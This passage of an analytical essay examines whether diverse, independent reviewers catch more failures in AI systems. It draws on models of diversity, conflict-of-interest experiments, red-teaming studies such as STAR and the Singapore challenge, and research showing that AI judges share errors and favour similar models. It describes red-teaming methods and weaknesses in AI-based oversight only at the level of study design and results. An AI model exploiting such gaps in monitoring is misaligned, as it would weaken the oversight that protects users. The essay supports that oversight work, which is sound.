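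A more serious problem for the simulation is that it hardly tests ability. In one typical run, the best searcher scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. The values on the circle are also random, so a searcher who does well on one circle has no skill that carries over to the next. A reviewer who has found dangerous flaws in ten earlier AI models probably does have such skill, and the simulation gives no reason to replace her with someone picked at random. *Diversity and Democracy* (Holman, Berger, Singer, Grim and colleagues, 2018) examines the modelling choices behind the result and its use in arguments for democracy over rule by experts. *The Diversity-Ability Trade-Off in Scientific Problem Solving* (2022) criticises the model for making the problem-solving task too simple and offers a version in which ability is more meaningful. A related replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem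 solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when.

*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) shows that the theorem also can't apply to a choice between only two options, such as whether to release a model. The diversity condition requires someone who can move from the worse option to the better one. With only two options, that person always gets the right answer, which the difficulty condition rules out. This objection doesn't apply to searching a model for failures, because that search has many possible results.

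It remains true that a team misses only what all its members miss, so the value of a new reviewer depends on who is already there. A fifth security engineer may add less than a competent nurse, even if the engineer would do better alone. Hong and Page restrict this point to differences in how people approach problems. They write that such differences may go along with race, gender or age, but that groups diverse in those ways often also have more conflict and trouble communicating, which the model leaves out. It also leaves out conflicts of interest, since everyone in it wants the best solution and accepts any improvement someone finds.

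### When reviewers vote

A review panel may have to vote on whether a system is safe enough to release. The classic result about voting is Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. If each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and they err independently, a majority is more likely to be right the more voters there are. With voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 65 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. If voters are more likely to be wrong than right, adding more of them makes the majority worse. Dependence can remove the benefit of adding voters. If all 101 repeat what the same expert told them, the majority is right only as often as the expert is. Eckhardt and Lee found that if most versions of a program get a few hard inputs wrong, adding versions makes the majority worse on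 those inputs even though it helps on others. In one of their invented cases, seven versions did better than any larger number.

Majority voting can also waste diverse expertise. If the nurse is the only member of a three-person panel who recognises a dosing error, the other two can outvote her, whereas a panel of three nurses would probably have stopped the launch. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini make a similar point about machines. If either of two safety systems can shut down a reactor, two different designs are better than two of the same kind, other things being equal, but diversity can make things worse when two out of three systems have to agree.

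A diverse panel works best if one member's objection is enough to trigger action, but this rule also raises more false alarms. If five reviewers each wrongly object to 5 per cent of safe releases, and do so independently, at least one will object to 23 per cent of them. A company might therefore let any reviewer force a closer look but require more evidence before it cancels a release.

### Adding reporting to the model

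None of these models includes a reviewer who finds a fault and does not report it. When Littlewood and colleagues calculate how much safer a program becomes, they assume that every fault found is fixed. An invented example shows how much that assumption matters.

If five reviewers each catch 30 per cent of failures and miss things independently, together they catch 83 per cent. A less diverse team of five might have the same individual catch rate but share training that hides half of all failures from every member. Each member would then catch 60 per cent of the other half, and if they did so independently, the team would catch 49 per cent of all failures. Adding more reviewers with the same training could not raise the total above 50 per cent.

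Now suppose the company lets the diverse team publish 40 per cent of its findings and the uniform team 90 per cent, perhaps because the uniform team negotiated a better contract. The public then learns of 33 per cent of all failures from the diverse team (0.83 × 0.4) and 45 per cent from the uniform team (0.49 × 0.9). The table also gives the results with the contracts swapped.

| Team | Failures caught | Made public if the company lets out 40% | Made public if the company lets out 90% |
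|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 83% | 33% | 75% |
| Uniform | 49% | 20% | 45% |

With the same contract, the diverse team always does better than the uniform team. But the diverse team with the bad contract does worse than the uniform team with the good one, and would need about 54 per cent of its findings to be released to catch up. The example is also favourable to the company because it assumes that findings are held back at random, while a real company would have most reason to hold back the worst ones.

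Hiring more reviewers under the bad contract barely helps. Ten independent reviewers would catch 97 per cent of failures, but the public would learn of only 39 per cent. No number of reviewers could raise that above 40 per cent, because the company's decision about whether to disclose a finding applies however many reviewers reported it.

Engineers call a condition that makes several components fail together a common cause. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes an emergency cooling system with two pumps, either of which can do the job. If each pump independently fails a tenth of the time, both fail only once in 100. But if a tenth of the time conditions are so bad that every pump of that type fails, the second pump adds nothing. Littlewood also warns that, in the worst case, making each component more reliable does little to prevent failures with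 a common cause. Similarly, training reviewers better does not remove a company's veto over what they publish.

Being paid by the same company can have a similar effect on reviewers, even without a formal veto. If all five depend on that company for their next contract, they all have a reason to play down a finding that embarrasses it.

Extra reviewers do help if they have separate ways to report. Suppose each of the five has a 40 per cent chance of publishing any failure she finds, independently of the others. Each then finds and publishes 12 per cent of failures, and the team publishes 47 per cent instead of 33. Twenty such reviewers would publish 92 per cent. This is a reason to want institutional diversity, but only if the institutions can decide separately what to publish. If twenty organisations have all signed the same confidentiality clause, a single veto can still block them all.

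One dissenter may be enough to make most failures public. If one of the five reviewers can publish everything she finds, while the company still releases 40 per cent of the team's other findings, the share of failures made public rises from 33 to 51 per cent. If her colleagues also tell her everything they find and she can publish that too, the share rises to 83 per cent, which is every failure the team found. She needs an outlet and an income that the company can't take away, and a company that chooses its own reviewers can avoid choosing her.

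## Laboratory experiments on review teams and biased judgement

Experiments, unlike formal models, can show how often real reviewers miss the same problems and whether working for a company changes what a reviewer believes as well as what she publishes. The most useful ones come from outside AI. Some vary who is on a team or what its members look for, and others vary whom a person works for.

### Reading as a tester, a designer or a user

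The easiest way to diversify a team is to give the same people different jobs. In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues tried this with professional software developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The developers looked for errors that the researchers had planted in requirements documents, which describe what a program should do before anyone writes it.

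On the first day, each developer reviewed two documents using the method NASA had taught them. Two days later, each learned to read from one perspective and then reviewed two more documents. "Testers" drafted a test for every requirement, "designers" sketched a design for the program, and "users" wrote a user's manual.

Twelve developers took part in a pilot in 1994, and 14 others in a second run in 1995. They all worked alone, and the researchers then grouped them into hypothetical teams of three, with one reader from each perspective, and credited each team with every error any member had found. The table gives the average for all possible teams. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the reading method made no difference.

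| Run and documents | Usual reading | Three perspectives | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, cash machine and car park | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
| 1994, NASA software | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.434 |
| 1995, cash machine and car park | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
| 1995, NASA software | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

The third row is weaker evidence for dividing up the work than it looks, because individuals also improved on those documents, from finding 24.6 per cent of the errors to finding 32.1 per cent. If three readers missed errors independently, that improvement alone would raise a team's score from about 57 to 69 per cent. So roughly 12 of the 14 points that the teams gained could have come from each person reading better, with little help from their differences. Under both methods, the real teams also found fewer errors than they would have if their members had missed errors independently. In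 1995, the designers found 11 errors in the cash machine document, and readers from the other perspectives caught all but two of them.

Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because everyone used the usual method first. The researchers had no control group that used it on both days, partly because they thought it unfair not to train every volunteer. In the pilot, the effect was also close to zero for the NASA documents, which the researchers attributed partly to long documents and too little training. Even in 1995, individuals did not do significantly better on the NASA documents.

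Basili and colleagues asked software developers to review from different viewpoints, rather than recruiting people from different professions. In 1995, they assigned these viewpoints at random. Years of experience in a role had little to do with how many errors someone found, and some experienced developers ignored their instructions. One admitted, "I reverted to what I normally do."

An AI company could copy this method without hiring anyone by telling one engineer to test a health chatbot as a parent would and another to test it as a nurse would. This might prompt one of them to ask about a child's dose, but an engineer pretending to be a nurse may still not recognize a wrong answer.

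Specific instructions seem to help reviewers find defects. Basili and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Porter in which some readers looked for a particular class of defect. These readers did about 35 per cent better than people who used a checklist or no set method, and were no worse at finding other kinds of defect. People who used the checklist did no better than those with no set method.

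### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers separately write a program to the same requirements. Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, recounts that each version went through a million automated tests, and that many failed in exactly the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99 per cent confidence level, the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

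They limited this conclusion to the one problem they set. Supporters of writing multiple versions replied that stricter development practices could bring failures closer to independence, and pointed to different results in their own experiments. The amount of overlap may well depend on how people work, but the original experiment shows that people who work separately can still make the same mistakes.

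### Racially mixed juries

Members of a review panel also influence each other, which experiments on people working alone can't capture. In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, Sommers (2006) studied 29 six-person mock juries in Michigan. Most participants were on jury duty at the time. Fourteen juries were all white, and the other 15 had four white and two Black members. The jurors watched a half-hour summary of the trial of a Black man charged with sexual assault, privately recorded their verdicts, and then had an hour to reach a unanimous decision.

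The mixed juries discussed more of the 46 main facts of the case, 30.5 on average compared with 25.9. They also made fewer factual errors (4.1 compared with 7.3) and left fewer of them uncorrected.

Most of the difference came from the white jurors, rather than from Black jurors supplying facts that the white jurors had overlooked. The average white juror was the first to raise 5.3 facts in mixed juries, compared with 4.3 in all-white juries. The average for Black jurors was 4.7. White jurors also made fewer errors each in mixed juries. Before anyone had spoken, about half the white jurors in all-white groups privately favoured conviction, compared with 34 per cent of those in mixed groups.

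The racial mix of a jury also affected which subjects jurors felt able to discuss. Racism came up in five all-white juries, and each time at least one juror objected that it was irrelevant. It came up in nine mixed juries, and jurors objected in only two of them. This is more like reporting a problem than detecting one, because someone had already noticed a possible problem and the others were deciding whether to discuss it. However, the jurors did not risk losing a contract by raising it.

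Sommers suspects that sitting with Black jurors made white jurors more anxious to avoid prejudice and therefore more careful with the evidence. He didn't measure their motives, so this is a guess. If he is right, the benefit may be limited to cases where race matters. A doctor's presence might make engineers more careful about medical claims, but it is hard to see why it would make them more careful about a security flaw.

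It is also unclear whether the mixed juries made better decisions. Only one of the 29 juries convicted, so Sommers could not compare verdicts, and nobody knew the right verdict. A blog post about a later study of mock juries, *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?*, reports that deliberating with more diverse peers changed individual minds but warns that this may not change the group's decision.

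### Diversity and performance in ordinary teams

*The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) tested a claim managers often hear, that diverse teams generally perform better. It combined 2,638 estimates of the correlation between a team's diversity and its performance, taken from 615 reports. The researchers searched in 13 languages and registered their plan in advance, including a rule that any correlation below 0.1 would count as insubstantial.

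The average correlations were 0.014 for demographic diversity, 0.020 for cognitive diversity and 0.042 for job-related diversity, all well below that line. Even the largest would account for less than 0.2 per cent of the variation in performance between teams. Disciplinary diversity falls partly under job-related diversity, which includes people's functions at work, and partly under cognitive diversity, which includes the subjects of their degrees. The demographic figure mostly concerns gender and age, and may be too high because researchers seem to have published fewer negative results.

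Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80 per cent of the correlations behind these averages lie between about −0.17 and 0.22, so diversity goes with noticeably better performance in some settings and noticeably worse in others. The relationship was more positive for research and development teams (0.058, compared with 0.020 for other teams) and for outcomes involving creativity or innovation. For cognitive and job-related diversity, it was also more positive when the task was complex.

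Correlations were also more positive in countries that are less collectivist and in those less accepting of large differences in power. That would fit Helen Longino's view that criticism works best among equals, but it is a comparison of countries, not team meetings. None of the factors the researchers had planned to test explained as much as 5 per cent of the variation. They had also hoped to test whether diversity helps more when people feel safe to speak up, but too few studies reported this.

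Testing an AI model is complex and takes some imagination, so the more favourable figures are probably the relevant ones, though they are still tiny. Nearly half the studies concerned management teams, whose performance can depend on many things unrelated to spotting errors. Most of the evidence is also correlational, and successful companies may find it easier to recruit diverse teams. These results are a good reason to doubt that every kind of diversity improves every team, but they are little help in judging whether a nurse would catch a dosing error that engineers miss.

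### Working for one side

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave people a reason to want a particular answer and measured how much this shifted their judgement. Participants in the experiments on juries and software had no such reason.

In their first experiment, 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half imagined that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29 per cent of the time and the second group 21 per cent.

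The gap is modest, but the pressure was modest too, since no money depended on the answer and nobody had to face a client. The auditors also had reason to watch for bias, because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. Some auditors worked out their own answer before judging the company's, and this made no significant difference.

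The second experiment used 112 people, recruited through newspapers and campus flyers, in groups of four. In each group, a buyer and a seller negotiated over a fictional company, each with an agent. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value. A panel of professors had valued it at $14 million, and agents whose estimates came within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3, so they had nothing to gain by exaggerating. The sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

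The agents knew their role might have influenced them but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'.

Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a fixed $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some depended on a reward the client could grant or withhold afterwards. These differences had no significant effect on the agents' private estimates, which favoured their client even when the fee was fixed.

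In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received the fixed fee, but how closely they dealt with their clients varied. Some never met their client, some sat beside the client and exchanged only paperwork, and some chatted with the client for a few minutes first. The two sides' private figures again differed, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Agents who never met their client seemed less biased than the rest, but the difference could have been due to chance.

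The second experiment can't rule out an effect of pay. It split 56 agents between three pay schemes and two sides, which left about nine in each group, so only a very large effect would have shown up. The agents were also playing for just a few dollars, while an evaluation company that gets half its income from one AI developer has far more at stake.

The better-supported finding is that taking a side changes what people sincerely believe. This fits the theory of "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), which holds that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. A safety tester who has spent months helping a company prepare a launch may therefore read an ambiguous result too favourably, even if her pay doesn't depend on her decision. The auditors and agents were all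 judging questions without a clear answer, so adding a doctor to her team may still help with results that leave little room for interpretation, such as a plainly wrong dose.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

A common compromise is to let reviewers keep their ties as long as they disclose them. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) shows that this can backfire. People who learn that an adviser has a conflict of interest generally don't discount the advice enough. Advisers, meanwhile, may give more biased advice after disclosing, because they can feel that disclosure entitles them to be biased and can exaggerate to offset the scepticism they expect. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, examines both mechanisms further. Other experiments have found that disclosure can increase the pressure to follow advice even when it reduces trust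 in the adviser.

Later work qualifies these results. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers a reputation to protect. The advisers told clients about the values of jars of coins and had a reason to make one jar sound more valuable. Deck and Tracy conclude that compulsory disclosure can make bias worse, but may be unnecessary if advisers have to compete for clients. In AI oversight, competition would protect the public if the public chose the evaluators, but when the AI company chooses them, they may compete by being lenient.

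In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that laboratory results are mixed, and that feedback, sanctions or social norms reduce the harm in some experiments. They argue that the encouraging results often come from experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection is a good one. The agents who valued the fictional company were not lying, and they could not have told anyone how much to adjust their estimates because they didn't know.

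Disclosure is still better than secrecy, since someone who knows about a conflict can at least ask for a second opinion. But when METR discloses that it depends on AI companies for access to their models, readers have to judge for themselves how much that has affected its conclusions.

### Varying the team and the payer together

These experiments can't settle whether a diverse team resists a conflict of interest better than a uniform one, because none of them varied both the diversity of a team and who paid it. Basili and colleagues and Sommers varied the reviewers' viewpoints or who was on the team, but gave nobody a reason to hide a problem. Moore and colleagues varied the agents' side and pay, but had each agent judge alone.

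An experiment that could settle the question might ask teams of three to review a health chatbot with 20 planted failures, some obvious and some debatable. There would be three kinds of team: engineers with ordinary instructions, engineers told to think like a nurse or a parent, and a mix of engineers and nurses. Half the teams of each kind would work for the chatbot's developer, which would decide afterwards whether to hire them again. The other half would get the same fee from a body with no stake in the result.

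Each reviewer would first keep a private log of the failures she found and how serious she thought they were, and would earn a bonus for accuracy. The team would then write a report for the developer. The logs would show what the reviewers detected, and serious failures that appeared in the logs but not in the report would show what was lost in reporting. Because working for the developer could bias the logs too, a separate panel would have to rate the seriousness of each failure in advance.

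If the teams with nurses logged more failures than both kinds of engineering team, regardless of who paid them, that would show that the nurses' expertise improves detection beyond what new instructions can do. The experiment would show that diversity also weakens the conflict of interest only if payment by the developer suppressed fewer findings in the mixed teams than in the others. Detecting this second effect takes about four times as many teams as detecting an equally large effect of the payer alone, so the experiment might need several hundred reviewers.

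An afternoon's laboratory work for a small fee can't reproduce the fear of losing a career. An experiment on professionals doing their real jobs would be more convincing. Economists ran one in the Indian state of Gujarat, where they changed how environmental auditors were chosen and paid, but not what kinds of expertise the auditors had.

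## Tests on AI systems: do different reviewers find different failures?

Several research groups have compared reviewers of AI systems. Some compared people from different demographic groups, and others compared AI models from different companies. None varied who chose or paid the reviewers, so the results concern whether reviewers detect failures rather than whether they report them.

### Matching testers to the harm

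Red-teamers tend to return to the attacks they know best, which can leave parts of a system untested. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt at Google DeepMind to prevent this. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot and tried to make it break a rule in a safety policy. A program wrote each tester's instructions by randomly filling in a template. The instructions specified the rule, how hard to push and what everyday use to imitate. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, they also specified a demographic group.

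The researchers compared the topics of the STAR conversations with those from two earlier exercises that had given testers more freedom. The STAR conversations covered about as wide a range as the earlier ones, but stayed closer to the topics the researchers had chosen.

Because the detailed instructions combined race with gender, they also revealed a pattern that simpler ones would have hidden. The chatbot was no more likely to produce hate speech about one race or gender than another, but it was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men.

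Even so, a team can work evenly through its own list and miss much of what troubles users. Weidinger and colleagues also looked at conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. About 30 per cent of these fell into a group labelled "advice and recommendations", compared with 1 per cent of the STAR sample. Another 13 per cent concerned software or image analysis, which did not appear in the STAR sample. The difference shows how much a test's coverage depends on who writes the list, though it is no criticism of STAR's testers, since STAR was a trial of the method on social harms.

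The researchers then tested whether people are better at finding failures that affect their own group. Members of the targeted group made half of the attacks, and outsiders made the rest. Their success rates did not differ significantly.

Group membership mattered more when people judged the results. Annotators from the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45 per cent of cases. For outsiders, the paper gives 30 per cent in its text and 39 per cent in a table. The table's figure is more plausible, because the same table gives outsiders 41 per cent for both hate speech and stereotypes. The gap between the two groups was statistically significant for hate speech (50 per cent compared with 41) but not for stereotypes (44 compared with 41).

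Annotators who belonged to the group objected more often to indirect references and flattering stereotypes than outsiders did. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge something offensive a user had said. They were also more likely to accept a disclaimer as a sign that the chatbot had behaved well.

Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If their ratings differed by at least two points, an arbitrator read both explanations and gave her own rating, and the researchers kept all three. Arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of picking a side. Some disputes arose because the instructions were unclear, for example about whether a fictional story that contains stereotypes breaks the rule. Clearer criteria might have settled those disputes without a more varied panel.

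Doctors and fact-checkers rated the conversations in their own fields. But the comparison between matched and unmatched annotators covered only hate speech and stereotypes, so it doesn't show how much the doctors added.

### How much groups disagree about harm

Most research on how people differ in judging AI outputs has been about demographic diversity. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues asked 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They excluded 19 careless raters, which left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with the three to five that safety researchers usually collect. Each rater answered 16 questions about problems such as dangerous advice, bias and misinformation, and a "yes" to any of them counted as rating the conversation unsafe.

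In-house safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the diverse crowd's majority view on 34 per cent of them. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe for 30 per cent of the conversations, and the reverse was true for only 4 per cent. A company that replaced its experts with a majority vote of this crowd would have passed about 105 conversations that the experts thought unsafe and flagged about 14 that the experts had passed.

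This doesn't prove that the experts were right. They write the guidelines that raters normally follow, so they may just have applied the company's rules more strictly. The researchers also chose the conversations to include plenty of both safe and unsafe ones, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a diverse crowd will always be more cautious than a small group of specialists, especially if the crowd decides by majority.

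A later study of AI-generated images suggests the opposite for one kind of harm. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups, each with its own combination of gender, age and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 images together with the prompts that produced them. The researchers deliberately favoured images that had divided five earlier raters trained in safety policy, so the study's figures probably overstate how much people disagree about typical images.

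The average differences between groups were modest. The probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Among ethnic groups, Black and white raters differed most, at 0.57. Generation Z and Generation X barely differed, at 0.503. When the researchers asked how harmful other people would find an image, the probabilities fell to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for ethnicity.

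Individuals disagreed far more than these averages suggest. Overall agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Rastogi and colleagues also used a measure from *GRASP* (2023), a framework for analysing disagreement between groups, which divides agreement inside a group by agreement between its members and outsiders. The ratio was 1.04 for women, so women agreed with each other hardly more than with men. It was nearly 1.4 for Black members of Generation Z. Adding one woman to an all-male panel may therefore change its judgements less than one might expect.

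To see whether such differences would change decisions, the researchers simulated small review panels. They repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, then counted the images that the first five would usually flag and the other five would pass. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 that the other raters passed. In each category, panels of women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed. Age made little difference for violent or sexual images, though Generation Z flagged more bias than older raters.

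Existing checks were also weakest on bias. The policy raters and two automated classifiers all passed 68 per cent of the images in the bias category, compared with 38 per cent of the sexual images and 35 per cent of the violent ones. When Rastogi and colleagues took the crowd's most common score as the right answer, all three checks missed many of the bias cases. The researchers didn't know the policy raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't tell whether the difference came from training or experience.

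Researchers at Google wrote or co-wrote all three of these studies. That is no reason to reject the numbers, and Google released both sets of ratings for others to check, but replications by people who don't work for an AI developer would be better.

### Judging a failure and finding one

In the rating studies, everyone saw the same conversation or image, so nobody had to search for it. If one person calls an image harmful and another calls it harmless, the second may have noticed the same stereotype and thought it trivial, rather than missed it.

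A dosing error is different because the engineers will probably agree that it is a failure once the children's nurse points it out. That would mean they had missed it rather than judged it differently.

STAR is useful because it separated producing failures from judging them. Members of a targeted group judged more of the hate speech conversations to be failures, but they weren't significantly better at producing failures. This supports including them when a company decides what counts as harmful, but gives much less support to the claim that they would search for failures more effectively.

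It isn't always clear whether one rater has missed a failure or the two disagree about values. Someone who has never heard a coded insult may pass it because she doesn't recognise it, while a person who has been its target can point it out. This is a difference in detection, even though both saw the same words. Rastogi and colleagues let raters answer "unsure" if they lacked the context to judge, but people often don't know that they lack it. One way to tell the cases apart would be to show each rater the other's explanation and ask again. A rater who changes her mind because she has learned something had probably missed the failure, but if she understands the explanation and still disagrees, the dispute is about values.

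Some disagreement among reviewers comes from mistakes or badly designed questions, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate it from sincere differences. A company that treats every disagreement as a different perspective may preserve errors.

### Testers from nine countries

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes an exercise that asked people to search for cultural bias in four AI models, in English and in regional languages such as Hindi, Thai and Vietnamese. IMDA, a Singapore government agency that promotes and regulates digital technology, ran the exercise with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence in late 2024. The participants included 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online.

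Before testing, the experts discussed which biases mattered most in their countries. The Indian participants asked to test for caste bias, which is not one of the nine categories in a common bias test designed for the United States. Vietnamese participants pointed out that age prejudice in their country is often against the young. An American team might not have looked for either, so local knowledge plausibly improved detection by changing what the testers searched for.

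The experts who met in person submitted 2,209 suspected failures, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. The online participants submitted 3,104, and annotators accepted 1,887. Among the failures from the in-person event, gender bias was the largest category at 26 per cent, followed by bias about race, religion or ethnicity at 23 per cent.

These totals show that the models had many failures to find, but not that a diverse team was better at finding them. IMDA did not give the same models and the same amount of time to a comparison team, such as a team of engineers or one that spoke only English. It also acknowledges that the testers used different prompts on each model, so the results for different models aren't directly comparable.

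Regional languages accounted for 69 per cent of the accepted failures. The models' safeguards may be weaker in those languages, or the testers may have been more at ease in them. IMDA accepts that the testers' language skills had some influence. A fairer comparison would use the same questions in English and each regional language, and have bilingual annotators judge the answers by the same standard.

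The scoring rules also shaped the results. Testers earned three points for a failure that took one prompt and one point for a failure that took three. Unsurprisingly, 86 per cent of the accepted failures took a single prompt. A team scored this way would have little reason to look for a problem that appears only late in a long conversation, such as the dosing error.

Some of the accepted failures may not have been failures. Several prompts made a model choose between two groups, and IMDA suspects the model may have picked whichever group came first. Annotators also faced cases where local experts could reasonably disagree. In one, a man from the Indian state of Bihar wanted help finding a partner, and a tester objected when the model suggested cities in Bihar. IMDA notes many people in India prefer a partner from their own region.

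Singapore has since widened the exercise. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second round in which over 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested whether AI applications leak data. Singapore and Japan have also tested models together in ten languages, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives at the 2025 AI Action Summit* (2025).

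### AI models as reviewers

People are slow and expensive reviewers, so developers increasingly use AI models to grade other models. Rastogi and colleagues tried to get diverse perspectives from a small Google model by telling it whom to imitate. When they told it to rate images as a member of a particular demographic group would, its scores had a correlation of about 0.23 with that group's real scores, compared with 0.02 without the instruction. A correlation of 0.23 is still far too weak for the model to replace the people it was imitating, though a larger model might do better.

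A company could instead use models from several developers, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to measure whether they do.

Simple agreement is a poor measure, because two accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right. The researchers therefore compared the agreement they observed with the agreement they would expect from two independent models of the same accuracy:

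similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For multiple-choice questions with m options, and models that are right with probabilities a and b,

expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (m − 1)

The first term is the chance that both models are right. The second is the chance that both choose the same wrong answer. A similarity of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative score means they agree less often.

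Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of a set of four-option questions right. Independent models would agree on about 65 per cent. If these two are both right on 70 per cent and give the same wrong answer on another 10 per cent, they agree on 80 per cent, and their similarity is about 0.42. The full measure also uses each model's confidence in each option, so two models that are both nearly undecided count as similar even if they favour different options.

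Goel and colleagues then had nine AI judges mark written answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model's answers right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model's 67 per cent. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent.

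A judge whose own answer is wrong will give credit to any model that makes the same mistake, even without anything like loyalty to that model. It will therefore tend to approve the errors it would have made itself, which are the ones a second reviewer is supposed to catch.

The researchers also sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this pattern. If the trend continues, AI reviewers will become more alike as their mistakes become harder for people to notice.

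### Why counting vendors overstates diversity

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. The last column of the table shows how much more often a pair agreed if the same company had made both models, after controlling for other features such as accuracy.

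| Leaderboard | Models | Agreement expected from random guessing | Average agreement | Extra agreement within a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 33% | 60% | 2 points |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 13% | 42% | 7 points |

On HELM, using models from different companies made hardly any difference. Accuracy mattered more and, as in Goel's results, accurate models tended to share errors. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A customer who used both as independent reviewers would have gained almost nothing from the second.

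Models can easily share wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A badly worded question may lead many otherwise unrelated models to the same mistake. This matters to a scientist who wants to explain the overlap, but less to someone who relies on the reviewers and faces a problem long familiar to software engineers, that some inputs are hard for everyone.

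*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, preprint, September 2026) proposes a way to predict which models are likely to fail together, using only their written answers. The researchers collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They then measured how much space a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, saved by compressing two models' answers together rather than separately. Large savings mean that the answers share patterns. The researchers also scrambled each answer and repeated the measurement to remove similarities that came only from how often particular characters appeared.

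Pairs of models with less similar patterns were less likely to share wrong answers across ten sets of exam questions. The correlation between dissimilarity and shared errors was −0.22 after controlling for the models' ability and for differences in what their answers meant. It was negative on all ten sets, but clearly different from zero on only four. The least similar pairs had about half as much shared error beyond chance as the most similar pairs. With ability held constant, differences in meaning alone didn't reliably predict whether two models would fail together. Two AI reviewers that express different opinions may therefore still make the same mistakes.

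An outside evaluator could use this test without access to a model's inner workings. But a correlation of −0.22 is weak, and Tieman and Markou have not shown that a panel chosen this way catches more errors. They studied only pairs of models and did not change any model to see whether its errors changed.

All three studies measured shared errors mainly on questions with known answers, such as exam questions. Two models that fail the same chemistry question might still flag different problems in a long medical conversation. The models that Goel and Kim studied are also now well behind the best current models. The three studies give a strong reason not to assume that models from different vendors provide independent checks, but they don't show how much the reviewers' errors would overlap in a real safety review. Using AI reviewers also doesn't remove self-policing, since the developer can still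 choose the model, write its instructions and ignore its findings.

### Testing teams against known flaws

Neither STAR nor the Singapore challenge could measure how many failures its testers missed, because nobody knew how many there were. AI researchers could solve this by planting errors, as in the software experiments. They could train a model to misbehave in, say, 30 specific ways and keep the list secret from the reviewers.

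A team of engineers and a mixed team could then search for the 30 flaws under equal conditions. The researchers should record which flaws each team finds, as well as how many. Suppose the engineers find 15 and the mixed team finds 12, but 10 of those 12 are ones the engineers missed. Together, the two teams have found 25. A second team of engineers might also find 15, but only two or three that the first team missed.

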